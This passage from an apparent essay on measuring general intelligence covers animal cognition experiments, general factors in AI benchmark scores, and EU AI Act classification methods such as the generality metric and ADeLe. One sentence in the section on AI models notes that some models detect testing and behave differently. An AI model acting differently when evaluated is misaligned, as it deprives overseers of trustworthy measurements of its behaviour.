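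These averages are uncertain because many of the studies were small, and most of the data came from researchers who had attended the same workshop or were known to those who had. The averages also depend on the measure used, since the time animals needed to solve different versions of a task tended to be less repeatable than whether they solved it. Still, including unpublished data probably made the estimates more realistic, since published figures for different versions were higher than those Cauchoix and colleagues calculated from raw data.

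Individual pheasants can perform inconsistently on two nearly identical tasks. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) gave nine tasks to 31 chicks they had raised under the same conditions. In one task, the chicks learned that food was under a green marker and not a blue one. In another, the markers were yellow and pink. Scores on the two tasks had a correlation of −0.07. The chicks also had to adjust when the experimenters switched the rewarded colour, and scores on the two versions of that task had a correlation of 0.13. With only 31 birds, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3, but even 0.3 would be low for two tasks that differ only in colour.

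In the same study, the first factor across all nine tasks explained 24% of the variance, no more than chance would produce. van Horik and colleagues also analysed each of the 84 possible sets of six tasks, and in 14 of them the first factor explained more variance than chance would produce. All 14 included the same three tasks, which were tearing through paper to get a worm, catching a moving worm and the first switch of colours. Only 20 of the 84 sets include all three, so evidence for a general factor depended almost entirely on whether a researcher happened to choose those tasks.

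### How noise hides a factor and motivation creates one

Unreliable tasks usually make a general factor look weaker than it is. If the errors in two tasks are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the repeatabilities of the two tasks. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.8 and both repeatabilities are 0.25. The observed correlation is then only 0.2. In a battery of five such tasks, the first component's share of the variance would fall from 84% to 36%, which is close to the 38% from Matzel's mice. That doesn't prove that the mice have a strong general ability, because their tasks may have been more reliable than this. But it does mean that nobody can interpret a share of 38% without knowing how reliable the tasks were.

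Repeating the tasks helps. If each animal took each task four times and the researcher averaged the results, the repeatability of the averages would be 0.57 and the observed correlation about 0.46. The drawback is that animals learn from being tested. In the data that Cauchoix and colleagues collected, repeatability averaged 0.42 in analyses with two or three repetitions and 0.22 in those with seven or more, perhaps because most animals had reached the same level by then.

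Errors can also create a general factor when the same thing affects performance on every task. A bird that is hungry on the day of testing may work harder at them all. In the study of wild babblers, *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, the researchers tried to detect such effects by weighing each bird before testing, recording how efficiently it found food and timing how long it took to approach the equipment. They also left at least a day between tests.

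A test can be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results each time, and still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the property it is said to measure. For example, a bird that is always bold may always score well on a task that rewards boldness, and the researcher may take its consistent scores as evidence of intelligence. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, point out that psychologists have seldom checked the validity of the tests they use on animals, although they routinely do so for human tests.

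### The same problems in AI models

AI models are easier to test than goldfish in some ways, because an evaluator can run many copies of the same model, erase all trace of earlier attempts and repeat a question under hundreds of different conditions. Macphail's method of varying one factor at a time therefore takes much less work to apply to models, but it is no easier to complete, because the number of possible instructions is unlimited.

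A model can memorise answers much as the pigeons memorised arrangements if test questions or their answers were in its training data, which is called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions of a certain kind, but a fifth of the questions in a benchmark were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. Rewording the old questions may not help, just as switching from red to yellow didn't give the pigeons a new problem. Questions written after the model was trained, or always kept private, are a better test because, like the first attempts in Thomas's experiment, they show what the model can do before it has had a chance to learn the particular answers.

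Low scores are harder to interpret because a model's score can depend on the wording of the instructions, the format of the answer, the tools it can use, how much it can reason and how many attempts it gets. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for finding conditions that bring out a model's abilities. A model that solves a problem but gives its answer in the wrong format may score zero, and more elicitation might correct this, as training with hands helped the crows. The fixes differ from model to model, so identical conditions aren't necessarily fair.

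Comparisons between people and models can repeat the faults of the ape studies. A person might see a puzzle as a picture while a model receives the same puzzle as rows of numbers. The model might have read thousands of similar puzzles, and the person might have had a practice round. Any difference in their scores could then be due to these conditions as well as to ability.

Some recent models can also detect signs that they are being tested. If a model then behaves differently, its score is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

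### Two scores for one model

The test conditions would matter to a regulator, as a hypothetical result on ARC-AGI-3 shows. This reasoning benchmark places a player in unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading AI models scored below 1%. Suppose a later model scores 100% in a test setup that its developer has adapted for it, but only 70% in the standard one.

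The model is the same in both setups, so the 30-point gap reflects the setup. Suppose a rival model scores 75% in the standard setup, where the first model scored 70%. Comparing the rival's 75% with the first model's 100% would reverse their ranking. This is the same mistake a researcher would make by putting food 6 metres from an ape and a toy 2 metres from a child. If a law set a cut-off at 80%, the first model would be above it in one setup and below it in the other.

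Which score a regulator should use depends on the question. The standard setup is better for ranking models because they all face the same conditions, even if those suit some better than others. But Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act concerns what a model is "capable" of, so the adapted score is better evidence there. A model that solves every environment with some help is capable of solving them, just as pigeons that match new images after 20 pecks are capable of matching.

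The regulator would have to check what help the model received. A setup that lets a model keep notes or use its normal tools removes an obstacle. If the setup contains hints about particular environments, part of the score reflects the work of whoever wrote the hints, and the model should have to repeat its success in environments that nobody had seen when the setup was designed. Publishing both scores would also be worthwhile. By Colombo and Scarf's reasoning, the difference between them is itself a finding, because companies that build on the model can use it to estimate how much adaptation they may have to do.

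Neither score would be enough to show that a model lacks an ability, which a company has to argue when it asks the European Commission to treat its model as narrow. Such a company has little reason to look for the conditions in which its model does best. Macphail's rule could set the burden of proof. The company would have to show that its model still fails after competent people have varied the instructions, tools and time allowed, and that it passes easier tasks in the same format. Since nobody can try every variation, the regulator would have to decide in advance how much effort is enough.

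## General factors in the benchmark scores of AI models

Even careful tests of a model cover only the tasks that somebody thought to include. The scores would be much better evidence about other tasks if AI models had something like *g*. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for it with the method psychologists use. The calculation is the same, except that each row in the table of scores is a language model instead of a mouse and each column is a benchmark instead of a maze.

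In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the entries were slightly altered copies of one another. Such copies get similar scores on every test, so an analyst who counts them as separate models will be far too confident in the result. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, models that had vanished from the site three months later, and models that had similar names and the same number of parameters. This left 591 models. Larger samples gave much the same results.

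These models had taken 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) reports a mean correlation between tests of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people and 0.22 in Matzel's mice. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the models are intelligent or mainly show achievement, meaning what they have already learned.

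### Bigger and newer models

A positive manifold can easily arise when some members of a sample are better at everything for an obvious reason, as the male mice were in Galsworthy's first experiment. With AI models, the obvious reasons are size and age, since larger and newer models tend to score higher on most benchmarks.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size from the correlations between tasks. The study used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and working out what shape a piece of code will draw. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for the number of parameters in each model. A correlation of 0.64 means that one task accounts for 41% of the variance in another,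 and a correlation of 0.48 means 23%. Size therefore explains a good part of the correlation between tasks, but most pairs of tasks are still positively correlated among models of the same size.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When Kearns included size and put the scores on a different scale, this factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36%. But the change of scale was enough to split it, since the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37% when Kearns left size out. The new scale stretches differences near the top and bottom, so a rise from 95% to 99% can count about ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 54%. How dominant the general factor looks can therefore depend on the scale an analyst chooses.

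Companies seldom publish the number of parameters in the most advanced models, so Krakauer and Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Krakauer had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance before the adjustment and 77% after it. Zhu used a public leaderboard from July 2026 with 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Only 96 of them had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first factor's share of the common variance (the variance that the benchmarks share) fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after the adjustment. This drop of 14.9 points is a very uncertain estimate, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

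Adjusting for date can also remove some of the evidence for a shared ability. Newer models may do better at both law and mathematics because developers have improved an ability that serves both, and that improvement is part of the trend that the adjustment subtracts.

Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four later models. Krakauer attributes this to developers beginning to specialise, for example by training some models to reason at length before they answer.

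The last of these figures is too weak to support a conclusion. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models at random, the first component reached 64% about one time in twenty, and chance would produce such a figure more often with only four models. The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, but it could have causes other than specialisation. The later models' scores would also correlate less strongly if the models were closer together in ability or had nearly reached the top of the scale on some tests.

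Krakauer finds another sign of specialisation by subtracting the first component from the scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the mean was −0.24. Most of this follows from the subtraction itself. The five tests had almost equal weight in the component, so each model's remainders add up to about zero. A model above zero on one test must be below zero on another, which makes the mean correlation about −1/4 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive, such as competition mathematics with graduate-level science questions and school arithmetic with programming, are more informative.

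### How many factors there are

Researchers who agree that the first factor is large disagree about how many others there are, partly because they use different rules to decide how many to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component that accounts for more variance than a single test does. Parallel analysis keeps a component only if it is larger than nearly all of the corresponding components in random datasets of the same size. In Krakauer's analysis of nine models on six benchmarks, the second component accounted for as much variance as 1.49 tests, so Kaiser's rule would keep it. Parallel analysis rejects it because random data produced a larger second component 65% of the time.

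*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors, including one for understanding long documents and one for social and ethical judgement. It used Kaiser's rule and also required the factors to cover 85% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used parallel analysis and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. An early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three.

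| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |

The rule cannot be the whole explanation, since four of the five studies used parallel analysis. The choice of tests and the number of models also matter. A battery of 44 tasks that includes summaries, conversations and ethical questions is more likely to show separate factors than a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. With thousands of models, the columns of the random table used for comparison hardly correlate, so parallel analysis can detect even a minor factor in the real data. With Zhu's 96 configurations, a second component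 had to account for as much variance as 1.57 tests, but it accounted for only as much as 0.91 tests.

The number of factors may not matter much in practice if the extra ones are small. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), up to three components pass parallel analysis, but the first accounts for almost 70% of the variance.

In a more practical test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other 11. Zhu did this for the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. A plain average of the 11 scores accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement is small, but Zhu's statistical interval excludes zero. It appeared with linear methods, which add up weighted scores. With tree-based methods, which sort models into groups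 by their scores, the single number did better, although these methods were less accurate overall. A set of benchmarks can therefore have only one factor by the usual rule and still contain useful information that a single number leaves out.

The 77% matters more to a regulator than the number of factors. In the earlier example based on Matzel's mice, five scores together accounted for only about 13% of the variance in a sixth. A language model's average benchmark score is a far better predictor of its score on another benchmark, as long as the model and the benchmark resemble those in the sample.

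Much larger samples don't settle whether the general factor is needed for such predictions. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They preferred a general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark. They tested each structure by using it to predict answers they had held back. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, their preferred structure rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. But six unrelated factors without a general factor also reached 95%. The case for including the general factor rests mainly on the correlations between benchmarks, which six unrelated factors cannot reproduce.

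### What the factor might be

Some correlation between benchmark scores remains after researchers adjust for size or date, and shared training data could explain it. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A developer who collects more text, or filters it better, will probably get a model that knows more about otherwise unrelated subjects, such as law and chemistry. This would be a version of Thomson's overlapping processes. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and a company with enough money can work on all of them at once. Hardy and colleagues found that differences between the contributors who submitted models accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than differences in the models' architecture did.

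Most of the benchmarks also share a format, with questions and answers in text, so a model that often misreads instructions will lose marks on all of them. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests, in text and picture versions, and gave them to ten models. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. On one of the tests, a set of pattern puzzles, scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the same average. With at most ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, but the result is a reason to doubt that a factor found in text benchmarks extends to other kinds of task.

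A shared ability would explain both the correlations and why 11 benchmarks predict a twelfth so well, but so would shared data, similar tests or a company that improves everything at once. Experiments could distinguish between these explanations better than more correlations can. Researchers could train a model on one kind of problem, as Matzel's group trained working memory in mice, and measure whether it improves at unrelated kinds. The factor analyses described here all use scores from already finished models.

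Whatever its cause, the general factor in AI models is more like *G*, the factor between species, than *g*, the factor within a species. Models from different companies differ in design, size and training, much as a macaque and a lemur differ in brain and way of life, while mice from one laboratory are far more alike.

*G* can arise without any general ability. A company can improve several separate skills at once by adding better legal texts, code and mathematics problems to the training data for its next model, much as evolution might improve several separate skills in a lineage of animals. The closest equivalent to *g* would be a factor among models that one developer had trained several times with the same design and data but different random starting values. The correlations between tests could be close to 1 across companies but close to zero among these near-identical models, as in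 the example of three species with memory and tool tasks.

Many models in the samples are also too closely related to count as independent evidence. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are adaptations or mixtures of a few base models. A large sample can therefore reflect the peculiarities of a small number of model families. Biologists face the same problem when they compare closely related species, which inherited many of their traits from the same ancestor.

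### Adding a chess engine and a protein model

A general factor describes how scores vary across a sample of models, so it cannot show whether any one model is narrow. Suppose four chatbots and two specialist systems take four tests, each scored from 0 to 10.

| System | Law | Maths | Chess | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Chatbot B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Chatbot C | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
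| Chatbot D | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Chess engine | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Protein model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Among the four chatbots, the mean correlation between tests is 0.73, the same as in Ilić and Gignac's sample, and the first component accounts for 80% of the variance. The next table shows how that percentage changes when the sample includes the specialists, first with all four tests and then with only law and maths.

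| Sample | All four tests | Law and maths only |
|---|---|---|
| Four chatbots | 80% | 80% |
| Four chatbots, chess engine and protein model | 51% | 93% |

When all four tests are included, the specialists weaken the general factor because each specialist scores perfectly on one test and zero on the rest. The correlation between chess and protein structure falls from 0.6 to −0.54, although nothing about the chatbots has changed.

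When the only tests are law and maths, adding the two specialists strengthens the evidence for a general factor, even though they are the narrowest systems in the table. Both score zero on both tests, far below the average chatbot, which raises the correlation between the law and maths scores from 0.6 to 0.85.

Most real batteries resemble the one with only law and maths, since they contain no test that a chess engine or a protein model would do well on. Such systems seldom even enter the sample. Zhu included a configuration only if it had scores on at least eight of 13 benchmarks, and a protein model that accepts only amino-acid sequences cannot attempt a question about law. The general factor therefore comes from models that were already broad enough to take most of the tests.

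Giving each system its own general score doesn't solve the problem. In the chatbots' first component, the four tests have equal weight and the same spread, so a system's general score depends only on its average. The chess engine averages 2.5, so an assistant that scored 2.5 on every test would get the same general score, even though the chess engine can do only one thing.

Predictions can fail just as badly. Among the chatbots, each extra point in chess goes with an average of 0.8 extra points in law. An evaluator who applied that relation to the chess engine would predict a law score of 9 out of 10, but its real score is 0. The evaluator would discover the mistake only by giving the engine the law test.

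### Two uses of a single scale

A single scale can still be useful for comparing models that everyone accepts are broad. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale even if they have taken different benchmarks. The index builds on work by Ho and colleagues, who combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models in this way, as Zhu describes. The basic idea is that a model's score depends on how far its ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

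expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with ability. If *a* is 1, a model with an ability of 2 should score about 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and about 12% on one with a difficulty of 4. Only differences between the numbers matter, so whoever publishes the scale can choose its zero point and units freely.

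A computer estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both. This lets researchers track progress over many years, even though old benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most models score close to 100%.

The formula assumes that one number can describe each model. Suppose a chess engine's only result is 99% on a chess benchmark with a difficulty of 4. If *a* is 1, its estimated ability is 8.6, far above that of a chatbot with an ability of 2. Requiring results on several unrelated benchmarks would prevent this error, but the index would then leave out the systems whose narrowness is in question.

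In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest using a single scale to apply part of the EU's AI Act. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Regulators now presume from a model's training compute that it has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring extra duties. The proposal would let them test for those capabilities.

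Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrate the method with 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming). The first component accounts for 69% of the variance, and they interpret it as general capability. Its weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. A model's score is the weighted sum of its four results, each expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, minus 5.25.

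The regulator would choose a reference model and use its score as the cut-off. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, though the experts suggest a stronger model would have been more realistic by July 2025. To save money, developers would start with MMLU-Pro and could stop if their model got less than 65%.

The experts tested whether small errors would change the ranking by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every benchmark result. The order changed for only about 9 of the 528 possible pairs of models. The ranking is therefore mostly stable, but small errors could still change the legal category of the few models close to the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94 in the example, just below GPT-4o, and another 2.3 percentage points on the mathematics benchmark would have put it above the cut-off.

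Faulty test conditions caused a much larger error. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues report this and describe their data as a mock example, which a regulator would have to replace with more careful measurements. The faulty scores also affect the weights and the 69%, because they were among the data used to calculate the component.

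The formula also lets strength in one area make up for a complete lack of ability in another. A model with perfect results on the first three benchmarks and zero in programming would score 2.92, higher than the 2.79 of OpenAI's o1-preview, which came second in the example and solved 95% of the programming problems. This may be acceptable if the aim is to find the most capable models, since a model with perfect scores in science and mathematics is advanced.

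Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula would give a score of −5.25 to a chess engine or a protein model that could not answer any of the questions, and the same score to a program that returned a blank page. This would be a serious fault in a test of generality, but they don't offer the formula as one and designed it for models that regulators already regard as general-purpose.

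## Measuring how broad a single AI system is

A regulator classifying a single model needs a measure that does not depend on which other models exist. The generality metric that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2021 comes close. It requires a set of tasks, a difficulty for each task and a record of which ones the system solved. Ideally the difficulty is based on the task itself, such as the number of steps in a puzzle, because basing it on how many other systems fail the task would make the result depend on those systems again.

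### How sharply success falls with difficulty

The evaluator plots the system's success rate, between 0 and 1, against difficulty. The area under this curve is the system's *capability*. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. *Generality* depends on the shape of the curve. The curve of a fully general system, which solves everything up to some difficulty, falls in a single step. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure departures from that step with the *spread*:

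spread = √(*C* × (2*H* − *C*))

where *C* is capability and *H* is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. When the curve is a single step, the solved tasks lie evenly between 0 and *C*, so *H* is half of *C* and the spread is 0. Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

Suppose a battery has 100 tasks, ten in each of ten domains, and the tasks in each domain are evenly spaced in difficulty between 0 and 10. System A solves the easier half of the tasks in every domain. System B solves all the tasks in five domains and none in the other five.

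| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50 | 50 |
| Success on the easier half | 100% | 50% |
| Success on the harder half | 0% | 50% |
| Average difficulty of solved tasks | 2.5 | 5 |
| Capability | 5 | 5 |
| Spread | 0 | 5 |
| Generality | Infinite | 0.2 |

An average score would make the two systems look identical. But anyone who knows A's curve can use the difficulty of a task in the battery to predict whether A will solve it, while difficulty doesn't help predict whether B will.

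The simple assistant solves only easy problems, but it solves them in every domain, so it also has a spread of 0 and is as general as A. This is why Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot generality and capability together. Even a program that solves nothing has a spread of 0, so a law that attached duties to high generality alone would cover useless programs.

A low spread also does not guarantee broad coverage. By the same formula, a system that solves every task in 95 of 100 domains and one that solves every task in only five both have a spread of 2.2. They differ only in capability, at 9.5 and 0.5 respectively. A system that solved a random half of the tasks in every domain would have the same curve and spread as system B, even though it neglects no domain. The metric measures how well difficulty predicts success, and specialisation is only one reason difficulty might predict success badly.

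Even so, the metric can reveal narrowness that an average would hide. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles that involve continuing a series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series with that kind of pattern and missed simple series with other patterns. In another test, 496 people tried to find the best routes through 23 mazes. No single factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variance in their scores, yet some individuals were very general. An individual can therefore be general in a population with no dominant general factor.

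The result also depends on how the evaluator defines difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sort irises into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. They first rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. On that measure, the most general program was a kind of decision tree. They then reanalysed the same answers, rating difficulty by how many conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, and the most general program was a support vector machine instead.

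### Rating what each question demands

Difficulty is even harder to define for a chatbot, because an evaluator has to compare, say, a legal question with a chess problem. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single difficulty value with a demand level for each ability, which is how much of that ability a question requires on a scale that starts at zero. The method is called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which reuses the ratings, describes them as the requirements that a fully competent solver must meet. *Nature* published the ADeLe study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on both ADeLe and the generality metric, says on his website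 that he has joined the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office.

Eleven of ADeLe's 18 scales are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, Zhou and colleagues suggest that asking where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might be level 4 for understanding what other people believe but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

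The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers write a rubric for each scale that describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three example questions for each level.
2. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, applies every rubric to every question.
3. The researchers run the model they want to evaluate on all the questions and grade its answers.
4. For each level of a scale, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, and calculate the model's success rate.
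5. They fit a curve to these success rates and find the demand level at which the model would succeed half the time. That level is the model's ability on the scale.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, correctly answered 62% of the questions that the researchers selected for knowledge of natural science. Its fitted curve crossed 50% at a demand level of 4.3, so its ability is 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average below 40% but wouldn't change its success rate at each level or its ability. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change its ability either.

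A model's profile across the 18 abilities can explain why it fails particular questions. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question requires much more of the second ability than the model has.

The scales depend on human ability, though not on other AI models. Zhou and colleagues wanted a level 3 in one ability to be comparable with a level 3 in another, so they tied the levels to how many people could answer. Roughly one person in ten should be able to solve a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. They based these proportions on how many people reach each stage of education, then extended them to the other scales as a rule of thumb. This is a reasonable start, but someone would have to test people on the questions to find out whether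 the levels match.

The estimates at the top of the scales depend partly on an assumption by Zhou and colleagues that every model's success falls to zero at a hypothetical level 20. They give that point half the weight when they fit the curve. They also had few questions at level 5 or above. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, answered 84% of the battery correctly, so testing stronger models would require harder questions. They propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10 that would leave the lower levels unchanged.

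### How far to trust the ratings

The battery contains 16,108 text questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Rating each question on all 18 scales requires 289,944 ratings. People would take far too long to produce that many, since one person needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against the final human ratings, with a low of 0.75 for knowledge of applied sciences. Before the meeting, the human raters had agreed slightly less with one another, at 0.83. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as the research team does, but weaker evidence that the levels are right, and Zhou and colleagues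 accept that there is no ground truth to compare them with.

GPT-4o was also used in the study to find faulty questions and, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to grade the answers of the 15 models under test, including its own. The researchers dropped questions when the two graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. These and other checks reduced the battery from 21,996 questions to 16,108. In a sample of 100 grades, 98 were correct, so the grading was probably accurate. But a regulator would want raters and graders that don't come from the company under test or its competitors. It would also have to decide what to do when a newer rater assigns a question a different level.

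A stronger test of the ratings is whether they predict which questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict success from the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a language model they trained to make the same predictions from the text of the question. The table shows how often each method predicts a higher chance of success for a question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong. Random guessing would give 0.50. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

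| Questions to predict | From demand levels | From the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The demand levels were most useful on material unlike anything in the training data, which is where a regulator would most need them. Once GPT-4o had produced the levels, the prediction took about four seconds of computing for each model, compared with 300 hours for the language model. But the predictions worsened most for models that reason at length before they answer. Performance fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the battery, which doesn't cover every combination of demands and has too few very hard questions.

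Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 preprint gives figures of 0.85 and 0.84 for those two models on new tasks. These figures measure how well the program ranks questions, not the share of results it predicted correctly.

The predictions are more direct evidence for the demand levels than for the ability scores. The program uses a model's past successes and failures to learn which combinations of demands the model can handle, and never uses the 18 ability scores. A regulator who saw only the profile would have less information than the program had.

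### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Both the generality metric and ADeLe, as Zhou and colleagues applied it, measure what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill is a poor guide to general ability because developers can raise it with training data or built-in knowledge. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and respond to a new situation by copying the move from the most similar one. With enough stored situations it could master the game, but it would be no better prepared for anything else. Chollet sees a similar weakness in the program that OpenAI trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to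 win.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Each task contributes roughly

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of a good solution that the system's starting knowledge and the simplest answer to its training examples don't supply. Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning. Experience is the amount of useful new information it receives while it learns, measured on the same scale. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.3 of experience and the other needs 0.7, the first scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5, so the first learned twice as efficiently. The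 full formula multiplies each task's result by the value that the evaluator places on the task, then averages the products.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly for a real system, because priors, experience and generalisation difficulty all depend on the length of the shortest program that would do a certain job, and no general procedure can find that length. Chollet's practical substitute was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles and the forerunner of ARC-AGI-3. The puzzles are meant to be new to both the system and its developers. They require only knowledge that people may be born with, such as that objects persist or how to add small numbers. Chollet says systems with more built-in knowledge shouldn't take such a test, and a model trained on much of the internet would have trouble meeting that condition.

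Critics doubt that the puzzles, or learning efficiency itself, capture everything people mean by general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition built so closely around one class of abstract puzzle may just measure aptitude for those puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue written in reply to Chollet, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. He also describes general intelligence as a matter of degree that depends on the range of tasks, and denies that a system either has it or lacks it.

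The EU's definition depends on what a model can do, so measuring learning efficiency is not enough on its own. Article 3(63) of the AI Act would cover a model that is competent at a thousand kinds of task even if it needed a huge amount of data to learn them, but it might not cover a highly efficient learner that had learned nothing yet. Efficiency matters more for predicting what happens after release, because another company could add many new skills to a model that learns quickly while staying far below the European Commission's one-third limit for adapted models.

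### When one task becomes six

Coding can count as one task or many under the EU's definition, and the same choice can make a system look broad or narrow on a numerical measure. A model might solve every programming problem, at all difficulties from 0 to 10, and be unable to do anything else. One evaluator divides work into six kinds: programming, translation, law, medicine, arithmetic and storytelling. Another keeps the last five but splits programming into building websites, querying databases, simulating bridges, finding security flaws, analysing data and writing games. Both set the same number of questions for each kind, over the same range of difficulties.

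| Measure | Programming as 1 kind of 6 | Programming as 6 kinds of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task the model can do | 17% | 55% |
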